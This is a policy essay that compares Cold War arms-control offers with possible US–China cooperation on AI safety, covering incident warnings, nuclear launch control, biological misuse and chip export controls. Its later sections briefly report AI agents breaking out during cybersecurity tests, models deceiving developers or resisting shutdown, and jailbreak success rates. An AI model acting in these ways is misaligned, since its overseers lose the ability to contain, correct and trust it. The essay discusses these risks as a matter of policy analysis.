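Meanwhile, both countries kept expanding their nuclear arsenals. According to estimates in Atomic Archive's *Nuclear Warhead Stockpiles*, the American stockpile grew from 25,830 warheads in 1971 to 28,537 in 1974, and the Soviet stockpile tripled from 6,144 in 1965 to 19,235 in 1975. The day after the naval agreement, the two governments signed a freeze on the number of their long-range missiles, but the freeze still allowed them to modernise their launchers, according to Atomic Archive's *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty I*.

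The naval rules did not stop every collision. American and Soviet ships bumped again in the Black Sea in 1988, during a dispute over where American warships could sail. But the agreement outlasted the Soviet Union, and American and Russian delegates toasted its fortieth anniversary in 2012. With Russia at war in Ukraine, the Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* (2022) expected no similar toast for the fiftieth.

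According to FAS, the United States and China signed their own maritime safety agreement in January 1998. It set up regular consultations between their defence ministries, but these were no substitute for clear rules for pilots. Three years later a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near the island of Hainan, and the two governments argued for 11 days over releasing the American crew.

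### Reagan's offer to share missile defences

By 1986 the Soviet Union had 40,159 warheads and the United States had 23,317, according to HumanProgress' *Nuclear Arsenals Dwindle*. The American advantage was in technology. Reagan's Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) was a research programme for shooting down missiles, partly from space. If it worked, the United States might be able to strike first and then block whatever the Soviet Union had left to fire back. According to the Nuclear Museum, this is why Gorbachev was suspicious.

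At Reykjavik on 11 October 1986, Reagan offered Gorbachev a treaty that would commit the United States to sharing the benefits of missile defence while both countries eliminated their ballistic missiles. "We are not building it for superiority," he said, according to the American minutes in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conversation*. The offer would have been very generous if the United States had carried it out, but Reagan gave up nothing by making it, because the technology did not exist yet and a later president would have had to hand it over.

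Gorbachev replied that he could not take the President's offer to share seriously. He said the United States would not give the Soviet Union oil drilling equipment, automatic machinery or "even milk factories", and that sharing high technology would be "a second American Revolution, and it would not happen". He had good evidence for this. The Western allies had restricted exports to the Soviet bloc since 1950, and American policy had prohibited the sale of the most powerful computers since 1974.

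Reagan answered that he would give up the project himself if he thought others would not get the benefits. Gorbachev said he did not think Reagan knew what the project contained. This reply suggests that Gorbachev doubted the rest of the American government more than he doubted Reagan's honesty. Even a sincere president could do little to ease that doubt in one afternoon.

Gorbachev wanted the United States to confine its work on space defences to the laboratory for ten years. The Americans still insisted on development and testing in their last proposal, recorded in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks*, and the summit ended without an agreement. Gorbachev was asking the Americans to stop developing their main advantage, and they were no more willing to do that than Stalin had been to stop work on his bomb.

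The same minutes contain a much smaller proposal, for centres in each capital that would exchange information to reduce the risk of nuclear war. Reagan was pleased with the progress so far and Gorbachev did not object. The two governments signed an agreement on the centres the following September. In December 1987, building on ideas from Reykjavik, they signed a treaty that eliminated intermediate-range missiles and let each side's inspectors watch the other destroy them. Neither deal required Moscow to believe that the Americans would one day share SDI.

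### What separated the successes from the failures

| Offer | Would it keep the rival behind? | Could the rival see compliance? | Did both sides gain at once? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baruch Plan, 1946 | Yes, until the final stage | Only with inspectors | No | Moscow refused |
| Test ban, 1963 | Not the Soviet Union, but it would have kept China without a bomb | Yes, from abroad | Yes, for countries that had the bomb | Moscow signed, Beijing refused |
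| Accident and naval agreements, 1971–72 | No | At sea, yes; accidents, only partly | Yes | Both accepted |
| Sharing missile defences, 1986 | Yes, if the United States broke its promise | Not for years | No | Moscow refused |

There are too few cases to prove which of these conditions matters most, especially since they tend to occur together. The test ban is the most useful comparison. The Soviet Union and China considered the same treaty in the same summer, and China, which the treaty would have kept from getting a bomb, rejected it. The split between the two countries could also explain the rejection, since Beijing had its own reasons to denounce a deal between Moscow and Washington.

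Verification seems less important when cheating brings no reward. Under the accidents agreement, neither government could be sure that the other would report a near miss, but both signed because neither wanted the other to mistake an accident for an attack. Verification also does not guarantee compliance, since Moscow openly resumed nuclear testing in 1961.

The agreements that worked largely did not limit the arms race. A country seeking superiority could therefore make offers its rival believed, as long as the rival's acceptance did not help the first country become superior.

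The American presidents who made these offers denied that they wanted dominance, which makes the record less encouraging for the Trump administration. Kennedy said that the peace he sought was not "a Pax Americana enforced on the world by American weapons of war". Soviet officials may not have believed him, but his denial allowed Khrushchev to accept without appearing to submit. Bessent's claim that China is talking because America is ahead makes it harder for Xi to do the same.

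### How far the comparison holds for AI

Kennedy could order a halt to American nuclear tests because his government owned the bombs. Private companies build the leading American AI models, so a president who promised China a halt would need legal power over several competing firms. Companies will usually learn of an accident before the government does, so an American promise to warn Beijing would mean little unless companies told Washington first. The naval agreement succeeded partly because officers who understood ships negotiated it, but many of the people who best understand advanced models work outside government.

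Software is also much harder to inspect than an explosion in the open air. AI development resembles underground testing, which the 1963 negotiators left out of their treaty because they could not agree on inspections. Satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show what its computers are training. Even the promise to report accidents is harder to check. Other countries would soon detect a nuclear explosion, and when two ships collide, both crews know. A company might be able to keep quiet about a model's escape from a test, so the other government would have to rely more on its own intelligence services and on the company's honesty.

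The American lead in AI may be very short. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and was still ahead in warheads in 1975. CAISI's reported estimate of the AI lead in May 2026 was about eight months. If American companies stopped training new models for six months while their Chinese rivals continued at the same pace, the lead would shrink to about two months. The United States would give up far more than it did with Kennedy's gesture, so the pause would be far more convincing, but a government that wants dominance is very unlikely to offer it. A joint halt would preserve the lead, so Beijing could object to it as Molotov did in 1946.

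Kennedy could also be relaxed about his lead because extra warheads added little once each country could destroy the other. Nobody knows whether a lead in AI would also stop mattering at some point. If it doesn't, the US and Chinese governments will be more reluctant to give up any advantage than Kennedy and Khrushchev were.

Osgood's method of small steps has one rough parallel in AI. Bunn counts the American promise to keep humans in control of nuclear launches among Biden's first small steps to reduce tension. China did not join that promise until the Lima statement of 2024. Khrushchev matched Kennedy's halt within weeks, but he had just been through the Cuban missile crisis.

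Arrangements for exchanging warnings, such as the AI incident channel, most resemble the agreements of 1971 and 1972. They leave both countries free to compete, and each can benefit from the first warning it receives. A promise to share the benefits of AI once America had won the race would be much more like Reagan's offer. A Chinese official could answer it as Gorbachev did, by listing goods that the United States already refuses to sell, in this case chips.

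## Which catastrophic risks can be separated from the competition

The Cold War offers that Moscow accepted left it free to catch up and helped both sides immediately. A danger from AI suits a similar carve-out if it passes four tests:

1. Both countries lose if the harm occurs.
2. Cooperating gives away little of either country's lead.
3. Each side can see whether the other is keeping its promise, or neither gains by breaking it.
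4. The two sides can discuss the subject without first settling their dispute over chips.

An engineered virus passes the test of shared harm because it could hurt both countries. But if a Chinese chatbot gave Chinese patients bad medical advice, the United States would lose little, so American officials would have no strong reason to help. The second and third tests limit how much a rival could gain by deception, so an offer requires less trust.

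The chip test matters because the dispute over chips may last for years. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reported that AI chips and export controls still divided the two governments after their presidents met in November. Some safety proposals depend on chips more than they seem to. For example, if both governments limited the computing power that companies could use to train a model, inspectors would have to count Chinese chips, and American officials would learn from the count which restricted chips had reached China despite export controls.

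### What rivals can share without giving away a lead

The United States has helped a rival with safety before. In the early 1960s it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, devices that prevent anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without authorization. The early devices were simple enough to describe without revealing weapons secrets, according to *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025).

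Many AI safety methods are harder to share because they also make models more capable. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) gives several examples. Developers train models to behave well using people's ratings of the models' answers, but the same training can instil whatever the raters prefer, including Communist Party ideology. A test of hacking skill can help train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs, which would be especially useful to Chinese developers who are short of chips.

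Safer AI could increase the overall danger, because people would trust it with more. RAND notes that American officials feared Pakistan would keep its nuclear weapons closer to readiness if it had permissive action links. A Chinese army with more reliable AI might likewise put it into weapons where the remaining faults could start a crisis.

RAND concluded that avoiding technical subjects might be safer. The two sides could instead discuss how to manage risks, how to report incidents and where to draw "red lines", meaning abilities or behaviour in a model that call for greater caution. Chinese researchers would probably discover most of the same techniques eventually, but RAND argued that a lead of even a few months could be important. If the American lead is about eight months, as CAISI reportedly estimated in May, a few months would be a large part of it.

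Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment would take more risk. In *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, Sheehan (2026) imagines a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, and thinks the United States would probably want even its adversaries to use it. The figures are illustrative, and nobody can measure safety that precisely. The example also leaves out who already has the technique. If American companies already use it, sharing it gives China the full 2 percent gain in capability, and the United States gets only safer Chinese models in return.

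That may still be a good trade. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Christina Knight and Scott Singer, Foreign Affairs, 2026) cites US government research which found that DeepSeek's R1-0528, released in 2025, accepted malicious instructions 12 times as often as leading American models. Common ways of bypassing safeguards drew harmful answers from DeepSeek's models 94 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for similar American models. Americans can use these open DeepSeek models too, so effective safeguards would make Americans safer.

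Knight and Singer want the United States and China to share how they look for dangers, but not what they find. The two countries could compare ways of organising a red team, a group that attacks a model to expose its weaknesses, without describing the attacks that worked. In some biological tests, researchers measure whether AI helps people of varying skill to make dangerous substances in a secure laboratory. American and Chinese experts could discuss the laboratory's security and which harmless substances to use instead, without revealing how they got the model to help. They could also discuss filters and usage limits that work outside the model, but not anything that requires access to its inner workings.

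Bucknall and colleagues compared four kinds of joint work by asking whether each would advance AI in general, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or let the rival do damage, for instance by planting a hidden flaw. Shared computing centres did badly because a rival could use them to build something dangerous. Joint testing was also risky because good testers know how to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks.

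They found it easier to recommend shared protocols, which mostly record what both sides already know, although governments may try to word them to favour their own companies. They also recommended joint research on verification, which means confirming a claim someone has already made. For example, an inspector might confirm that a company trained a model on the data it had named, which is less intrusive than finding out what data it used. Even so, an inspector inside a data centre could learn about its security.

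The objection that safety knowledge also improves capabilities is therefore a strong argument against sharing techniques but a weak one against sharing procedures. Another version of the objection is that good risk management is itself a competitive advantage. RAND has suggested that if AI accidents were frequent, a country that handled them well could gain in every part of the AI race. But preventing its own accidents does not protect the United States from Chinese ones.

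### Exchanging knowledge without bargaining

The main American proposals differ over whether the two governments should try to agree on anything. MacCarthy and Schonander don't think the governments should aim even for shared norms yet. They would have experts meet regularly to compare tests and safeguards, and perhaps promise to contact each other between meetings if something urgent happened. Red lines and limits on releasing models could come later, once the two sides had a minimum of trust. Triolo would start with red lines on AI-assisted hacking, biological risks, military escalation, stolen models and use by terrorists. MacCarthy and Schonander think this is too much to hope for in the next phase.

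RAND, by contrast, counts red lines among the lower-risk topics. The two views are compatible because a red line reveals few technical secrets but is still a promise that someone can break.

Sheehan, who calls this approach "AI safety in parallel", agrees that there should be no bargaining. If Chinese officials offered to do more on safety only in return for looser chip controls, he would want American officials to walk away, because half-hearted safety work wouldn't succeed. He also doesn't think the talks require trust. American officials can't take China's word that it is testing for a danger, but in a long discussion they can usually tell whether their Chinese counterparts have thought seriously about it.

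This kind of evidence is better than unsupported assurances because expertise is hard to fake. A delegation that can explain in detail how it tests models for dangerous biological knowledge has probably tested some. But as Sheehan admits, a government that understands a danger may still not act on it.

RAND's *Contingency Frameworks for Future U.S.-China Cooperation on AI Assurance and Security* (2026) assumes that keeping future engagement with China possible serves American interests, and proposes five lines of work to that end. Such preparation has mattered before. According to RAND's earlier commentary, the exchange with the Soviet Union succeeded partly because of previous contacts, while a lack of contacts hindered sharing permissive action links with China and Pakistan.

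### Human control of nuclear launch

Keeping humans in control of nuclear weapons passes all four tests. It also requires the least change, since neither country is known to be planning otherwise.

Biden and Xi's statement in Lima covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. *Trump Should Talk to Xi About Military AI* (2026), by two fellows at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, proposes that experts work out what human control would mean in practice. They might ask, for example, whether an AI system may sort through satellite warnings before an officer sees them. If the system wrongly reported an attack, and the officer had minutes to respond and no other information, human control would mean very little.

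Such talks could reveal how each country detects an attack and passes on orders, which would help an enemy plan an attack. The experts could limit this risk by discussing which tasks a machine should never perform, without discussing the equipment.

No inspector could confirm that a country was keeping a promise not to let a machine launch its missiles, but secretly breaking the promise would bring little advantage. The country would risk a war it had not chosen. A government that feared losing its leaders in a surprise attack might want automatic retaliation, but automatic retaliation deters an enemy only if the enemy knows about it.

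Chips need not come up. Biden and Xi made their statement at a meeting where they also argued about the chip controls.

Washington could repeat the Lima statement without giving anything up. It could instead give Beijing a list of the steps in US nuclear command that it will not automate, without waiting for a Chinese list. The Pentagon would lose some flexibility and secrecy, and critics would ask what the country had received in return, but the list would not affect the American lead in AI models.

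### Human control of major military operations

CNAS also wants the talks to cover conventional weapons. Armies have used AI to plan and target strikes in Ukraine and the Middle East, and American forces used it in their campaigns against Venezuela and Iran. CNAS calls military AI "the most tractable issue" for the two countries because both want to avoid accidental escalation. MacCarthy and Schonander leave military AI off their short list of technical risks.

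CNAS is probably too optimistic about targeting. An army that believes faster decisions win battles, as Hegseth does, has a reason to remove the people who slow them down. Nobody could tell from the damage whether a person had approved the strike. A promise to keep humans in charge of conventional operations would therefore be hard to check and tempting to break.

Rules for encounters between machines are more promising. CNAS asks what would happen if one country's autonomous drone ship collided with the other's. Naval officers could agree on safe distances, a signal that identifies a vessel as uncrewed, and a way to report malfunctions. This would reveal a little about how the vessels react when something approaches, which a rival might use to push them off course. But each navy could see for itself whether the other's ships kept their distance, and the two sides could agree on these rules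 without discussing chips.

CNAS's other example is an AI system that launches a cyberattack against the wrong target. Explaining this mistake would be much more awkward, because a government that apologised for it would be admitting that it had meant to attack a different target.

CNAS expects sceptics to say that any agreement would bind the United States more than China, which has a poor record of complying with a 2015 deal on cybersecurity. CNAS replies that Washington already has principles for military AI, which 54 other countries support, so American diplomats can promote them without accepting new constraints. This answers the concern about constraints but doesn't address the risk that China will cheat. Reaffirming the principles would also be a weak signal, because it would require no sacrifice.

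A better signal would be a promise that American uncrewed ships and aircraft will identify themselves and keep a stated distance from Chinese ones in peacetime. The Navy would lose some chances to watch Chinese forces closely, and Beijing could soon see whether the Navy was keeping its word. The two governments could do this through their existing work on military crisis communications, which they agreed in September to speed up, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026).

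### Warnings of serious AI incidents

The White House announced the incident channel, but its fact sheet did not define an incident, as Stan (2026) pointed out in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. If the definition is too broad, officials will get more minor reports than they can handle, and if it is too narrow, they may never send a report. Bucknall and colleagues add that the two sides would need to agree on who must be told, what they must be told and how serious an incident must be before it is reported.

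Godek and Elmgren's *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* proposes a permanent forum for this work. The two countries would use it to agree on definitions, exchange routine information, set procedures for notifying each other and review incidents afterwards. The paper models the forum on the 1998 US–China maritime agreement, because that agreement suggests such talks can last if they are regular, narrow and useful to both sides. But the agreement did not prevent the Hainan collision three years later, so the forum would also need to produce clear rules.

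The two countries have started work on definitions. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have published a glossary that gives American and Chinese meanings of AI terms side by side, according to China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026). China also has practical experience with incident reporting. RAND noted in January 2025 that all three of China's AI regulations required some reporting of incidents.

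A workable definition might cover an AI system that is acting on other people's computers without permission, that its developer can't yet stop, and that could harm people in the other country. It would exclude a chatbot that produces forbidden political content, which Chinese regulators have traditionally treated as a central safety problem.

A useful warning would describe what the system had done, which networks were at risk and how to protect them. It might reveal that an American company had a model capable of breaking out, but China can often learn this from the news. According to CNAS, four leading American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, revealed in summer 2026 that some of their agents had broken out during cybersecurity tests. Details of an unpatched software flaw would be more sensitive, because the other government could exploit it. The sender could withhold those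 details until a patch was ready and meanwhile advise people to disconnect the affected systems.

Hiding an incident is pointless if the AI system is spreading, because the other country will soon notice. But if the company has already contained the system, silence avoids embarrassment and the other government may never find out. Reviews could discourage such concealment a little, since officials would have to explain any concealed incident that later became public.

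Washington could make the channel more credible by disclosing American incidents first. It could promise to tell Beijing within three days about every serious escape from an American laboratory, for a year, whether or not China did the same. Companies would object, and domestic opponents of AI would gain new evidence, but the disclosures would not make American models less capable. The promise would have to cover incidents that companies would otherwise have kept quiet, because reporting what is already in the newspapers would not make the channel more credible.

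Both governments would also need staff who could judge which reports were serious. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models, set thresholds and authorise a response, support from national leaders "produces a channel rather than a process".

### Biological weapons and cyberattacks by terrorists and criminals

Biological weapons are much easier to separate from the competition than cyberattacks, though Bessent and many outside experts treat both as one subject, misuse by terrorists and criminals.

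For biological weapons, the two sides could exchange ways of testing whether a model helps an untrained person make one, ways of making the model refuse, and warnings about people who try to buy dangerous DNA. The greatest danger is that these exchanges would reveal biological knowledge or a method of extracting it from a model. Knight and Singer's rule of sharing the procedure and withholding the results would reduce this danger. China has some experience to offer. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab tested 18 language models for seven kinds of extreme risk and found biological and chemical dangers in most of them.

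Each side can also check some of the other's work without inspectors. American officials can download China's open models and test whether their safeguards hold, as they did with DeepSeek's. Chinese researchers can do something similar, since many already reach American models through intermediaries abroad, according to *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy 2026). Neither side can test models the other has not released. A Chinese company might save money by skimping on safeguards, but China would gain no military advantage from an epidemic started by terrorists.

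Knight and Singer find some encouragement in the case of He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist who announced in 2018 that he had edited the genes of newborn twins. The Chinese government at first praised the work, then punished him after scientists abroad protested, and later brought its rules closer to Western ones, at least on paper. But CNAS thinks mutual distrust over the origins and handling of COVID-19 will complicate any discussion of misuse.

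Washington could go beyond the Action Plan by passing serious warnings about suspicious DNA buyers to Chinese suppliers as well as allied ones. It would sometimes have to disclose details of an investigation or a company's customers, which some recipients might misuse. But Chinese suppliers could then turn away buyers whom American suppliers had refused, and the warnings would not help China build better models.

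Cyberattacks are harder to separate from the competition because both governments carry them out. After the Beijing summit in May, Trump told reporters that he had raised cybersecurity with Xi and that Xi had talked about American attacks on China, according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. Governments can also hire criminals or pretend to be them, so a promise to act only against criminals would be hard to check. A flaw that lets thieves into a bank can also let spies in, so a government that reports it loses a possible way to attack.

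The two governments have agreed to work together against money laundering through cryptocurrency. They could similarly exchange evidence about gangs that use AI to extort hospitals or attack banks.

Washington could go further by promising that when American AI finds a flaw in software that both countries' banks use, Chinese users will get the patch at the same time as everyone else. American spies would lose some ways into Chinese computers. China could use the patch to protect its banks, but it wouldn't get the model that found the flaw, so it would be no closer to building a model like Mythos.

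MacCarthy, writing without Schonander, has a more ambitious plan for both kinds of misuse. A neutral body would set standards for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and approved auditors would test every model against them before release. The United States could bar websites that distribute models from hosting foreign open models that had not passed American safety tests. MacCarthy thinks that otherwise each country will ban the other's models, which would hurt the many American companies that use Chinese ones.

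MacCarthy published this proposal on the same day as the Brookings article in which he and Schonander warned against using the talks to restrict open-source models. Chinese officials would probably see an American certificate for Chinese models as such a restriction, unless China had an equal part in writing the tests. MacCarthy would begin by exchanging information, with no expectation of agreement, so his plan is best read as a possible later result of the narrow talks.

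### Loss of human control over AI

An AI system that escaped human control could harm both countries, so loss of control easily meets the test of shared harm, but it does much worse on the other tests.

Experts could share methods for testing whether a model deceives its developers or tries to avoid being shut down, and for containing a model that does. But safety and capability are most closely connected here, because making a model follow instructions reliably makes it both safer and more useful, including to an army. The two sides could still discuss what to test for and how to keep a test secure, without sharing the training methods that make a model obey.

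A joint limit on development would be a far bigger step. The Center for American Progress, another Washington think tank, wants the Trump administration to discuss the pace of development with China. Under its proposal, the two governments would set up an "AI red phone" for urgent concerns and define in advance what kind of threat would require them to slow down. Bessent rejected a pause on 8 September, saying the United States could not stop "because the Chinese won't pause".

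His objection is reasonable as long as neither government can check what the other is training, because one that kept going in secret could gain an enormous lead. Bucknall and colleagues say that methods for verifying how companies use computing power are still at an early stage. Such checks would also require the two sides to discuss chips. A joint limit therefore passes only the test of shared harm.

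One objection is that the risks easiest to separate from the competition may be the least important. Nuclear launch passes all four tests partly because neither side wanted to automate it anyway, while the danger that could be worst depends on how fast both countries race. Sheehan concedes that safety in parallel "might well prove insufficient", in which case governments would have to adapt quickly. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr considers a more alarming situation, in which one country believes the other is about to build AI far beyond human ability. He proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. Meetings about testing methods would be a modest preparation for that situation.

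The objection is weaker for biological weapons, which could kill a great many people and still do well on all four tests. Incident warnings could also help with loss of control. If laboratories in both countries reported repeated escapes, officials who now doubt the danger would have evidence of it and might consider a limit they would refuse today.

The greater risk is that easy talks will replace hard ones. Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said after the September agreement that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reported. He was objecting to control by international bodies, but an administration worried about drift may also resist moving from exchanges with China to commitments, even if the exchanges go well.

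Verification research may be the best way to prepare for commitments, because it is among the easiest work for rivals to share. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists jointly tested ways to check nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which helped later arms control agreements. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* calls for faster development of similar technology for AI, so that countries that distrust each other can make agreements. It also recommends extending the American lead to gain leverage in negotiations, which would appeal much less to Chinese officials.

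Washington could build a system for checking how a data centre uses its chips, publish the design and invite Chinese experts to try to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues recommend open development, with rewards for finding flaws, because this makes it harder for either side to hide a way of faking compliance. Washington could demonstrate the system in the United States on older chips, which would require no exports and reveal little about the newest hardware. The system would also address Bessent's objection, since the United States could find out whether China had paused. The project would cost money, and opponents would accuse the administration of preparing to restrain American companies.

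The table summarises how each field does on the four tests. Cyberattacks and joint limits on development have their own rows because they do much worse than the most similar fields.

| Field | Do both sides lose? | What would cooperation give away? | Is cheating visible or pointless? | Can chips stay out of it? | What Washington could offer at some cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch | Yes | Little, if experts discuss tasks and not equipment | Largely pointless | Yes | A list of steps it will not automate |
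| Major military operations | Yes, from accidents | Some tactics | Visible in encounters; neither in targeting | Yes | Uncrewed craft that identify themselves and keep their distance |
| Incident warnings | Yes, if the incident could spread | Little, if details of flaws wait for a repair | Pointless if the incident is spreading; otherwise easy to hide | Yes | Its own unpublished incidents, reported first |
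| Biological misuse | Yes | Little, if experts share only procedures | Partly visible in released models, and largely pointless | Yes | Warnings about suspicious DNA buyers |
| Cyber misuse | Yes from crime, but each side also attacks the other | Flaws that spies could use | Neither | Yes | Simultaneous repairs for shared banking software |
| Loss of control: tests and verification research | Yes | Little from procedures, more from techniques | Partly visible, since expertise is hard to fake | Yes, if demonstrations use older American chips | A checking system that Chinese experts may try to cheat |
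| Loss of control: joint limits on development | Yes | Possibly the lead itself, if one side cheats | Neither, with present methods | No | Nothing that would certainly leave its lead intact |

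## How export controls and other pressures weaken the separation

On 16 November 2026, three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department issued a rule to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced American chips in other countries. The department justified the rule partly by the same dangers that Washington wants to discuss with Beijing. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) warns that such chips could be used to train models that help develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks.

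The Biden administration had reasoned similarly. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (January 2025) defended new chip rules by pointing to AI-aided hacking and mass surveillance. It also called it essential that "the world's AI runs on American rails".

This makes it risky for Chinese experts to speak frankly. If a Chinese delegation admitted that a Chinese model could help an amateur make a dangerous virus, American experts could suggest safeguards, but the Commerce Department could also cite the admission as a reason to refuse China more chips. China would run the same risk if it reported a runaway model through the incident channel.

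The American reasoning may be sincere. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, it makes sense both to discuss safeguards and to limit who can train such a model. But Beijing can't easily tell whether a warning is meant to start a conversation or to justify the next control.

### The rule of 16 November

Since October 2022 the United States had restricted shipments of advanced chips to Chinese companies, but those companies could still rent the same chips in a Malaysian data centre and use them over the internet. Under the new rule, a supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide a large amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to those companies' foreign subsidiaries.

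The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", the bureau's measure of computing power. One H200 chip scores about 15,800 by Nvidia's published specifications, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, explains that operators must add up the computing power of data centres that work together as one. An owner who starts serving Chinese customers after buying the chips also needs a licence. Officials will judge applications case by case.

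The rule took effect on 19 November, the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days, until 17 February, to get a licence.

Exporters also need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where US officials see a high risk of diversion. US-based companies are exempt if they file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

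The bureau exempted recommender systems, which shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, because these systems do not pose the same threat. Officials would have had little reason to do this if they had only wanted to hurt Chinese business. But they also applied the rule to companies without military ties. They wrote that it would "undermine the ability" of companies from the listed countries to train advanced models, so a Chinese firm training a large model for hospitals faces the same restriction as an army contractor. The text therefore gives some support both to the view that the controls are about weapons and to the view that they are about holding China back.

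*Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to a scandal at Nvidia. Jensen Huang had resigned as the company's chief executive the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang, a former head of the Singapore company Megaspeed. American officials suspect Megaspeed of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Megaspeed also provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports that Alice Huang helped broker $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia.

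The scandal probably explains the timing better than any plan to pressure Xi. Bessent had publicly complained that the Commerce Department was late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. When the rule came out, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written it. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had "never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". Officials in Beijing, who saw a new restriction on the day Trump left for Asia, had less reason to care about a quarrel between American departments.

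China's Foreign Ministry accused Washington of breaking with what Trump and Xi had agreed. According to Xinhua, it also called the rule "long-arm jurisdiction", China's usual term for applying American law to companies in other countries. The Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures but also asked Washington to return to "consultation and cooperation", Global Times reported. Xi then welcomed Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012, and the two later agreed that humans should take part in military decisions. The badly timed control evidently did not prevent an agreement that required little of either side.

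### The chips that China may buy but mostly does not

The United States still allows some sales of the H200 chip, and the chip's recent history doesn't fully match either side's account of the controls. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security stopped refusing licences for it by default (*Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, 2026). Exporters had to certify that American customers had enough chips and that the Chinese buyer had proper security, and an independent American laboratory had to test the chips. According to the law firm Pillsbury, exports to China and Macau could not exceed half the volume sold for use in the United States.

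Washington approved ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, and charged a 25 percent tariff on the chips as they passed through the United States. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, pressed staff to approve sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

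Few H200 chips reached China at first. *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals* (Quaggin, 2026) reports that Kessler told Congress in July that "very few" had arrived. In August ByteDance and Tencent received about 10,000 each, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that by November around 600,000 were in storage in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld permission for large imports. It also reports that Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from licensed chips of this generation in the quarter ending 25 October, then stopped shipping them without giving a reason.

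Bessent attributed the low sales to "a paucity of orders" from China. The stock in Hong Kong suggests that the Chinese government is holding back its companies, which need more computing power.

The sales make the American safety argument less convincing. A foreign data centre with Chinese customers now needs a licence once its computing power reaches a set threshold, and ByteDance's 10,000 chips have about 13 times that much. ByteDance's supplier also had a licence, and checks on the buyer may have reduced the danger. Still, officials who believed that this much computing power could bring a Chinese weapon of mass destruction much closer would hardly have approved the sale and taxed it. Beijing can reasonably conclude that money and market share also influence the controls.

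But Beijing turned away hundreds of thousands of H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, which weakens its complaint that American policy is stifling Chinese AI. Chinese negotiators are also unlikely to make concessions on safety in exchange for a chip their own government keeps out, though they may want better chips or the machines to make them.

### Does a longer lead buy time for safety?

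Supporters of the controls argue that a lead lets American developers be careful. If the developers are eight months ahead, as CAISI reportedly estimated in May, and find that a new model deceives its testers, they could spend three months on the problem and still be five months ahead. With only a one-month lead, they would have to choose between losing it and releasing a model they did not trust.

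A lead also gives defenders time. American banks can use the best models to find and fix flaws in their software before anyone with a slightly weaker model can exploit them. Bessent made a version of this argument after Shenzhen. According to AsiaOne, he called the American lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were already using in cyberattacks.

Chinese companies rent American chips abroad, which they would have little reason to do if the chips they could get at home were good enough, so export controls are probably slowing them down. Anthropic used its lead to hold back Mythos, which would have achieved much less if a Chinese company had already released an equally good model.

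A country can use its lead to work on safety only by letting the lead shrink, but the Trump administration wants the US lead to grow, and Bessent has already rejected a pause. If an eight-month lead is too short to allow a pause, it is unclear what lead would be enough. American companies also race one another, and export controls on China give Anthropic no extra time against OpenAI.

The argument would be much stronger if Washington said how it would use the time, for example by requiring three months of outside testing for the most capable models. Such a rule would also send Beijing a credible signal, because it would slow American companies.

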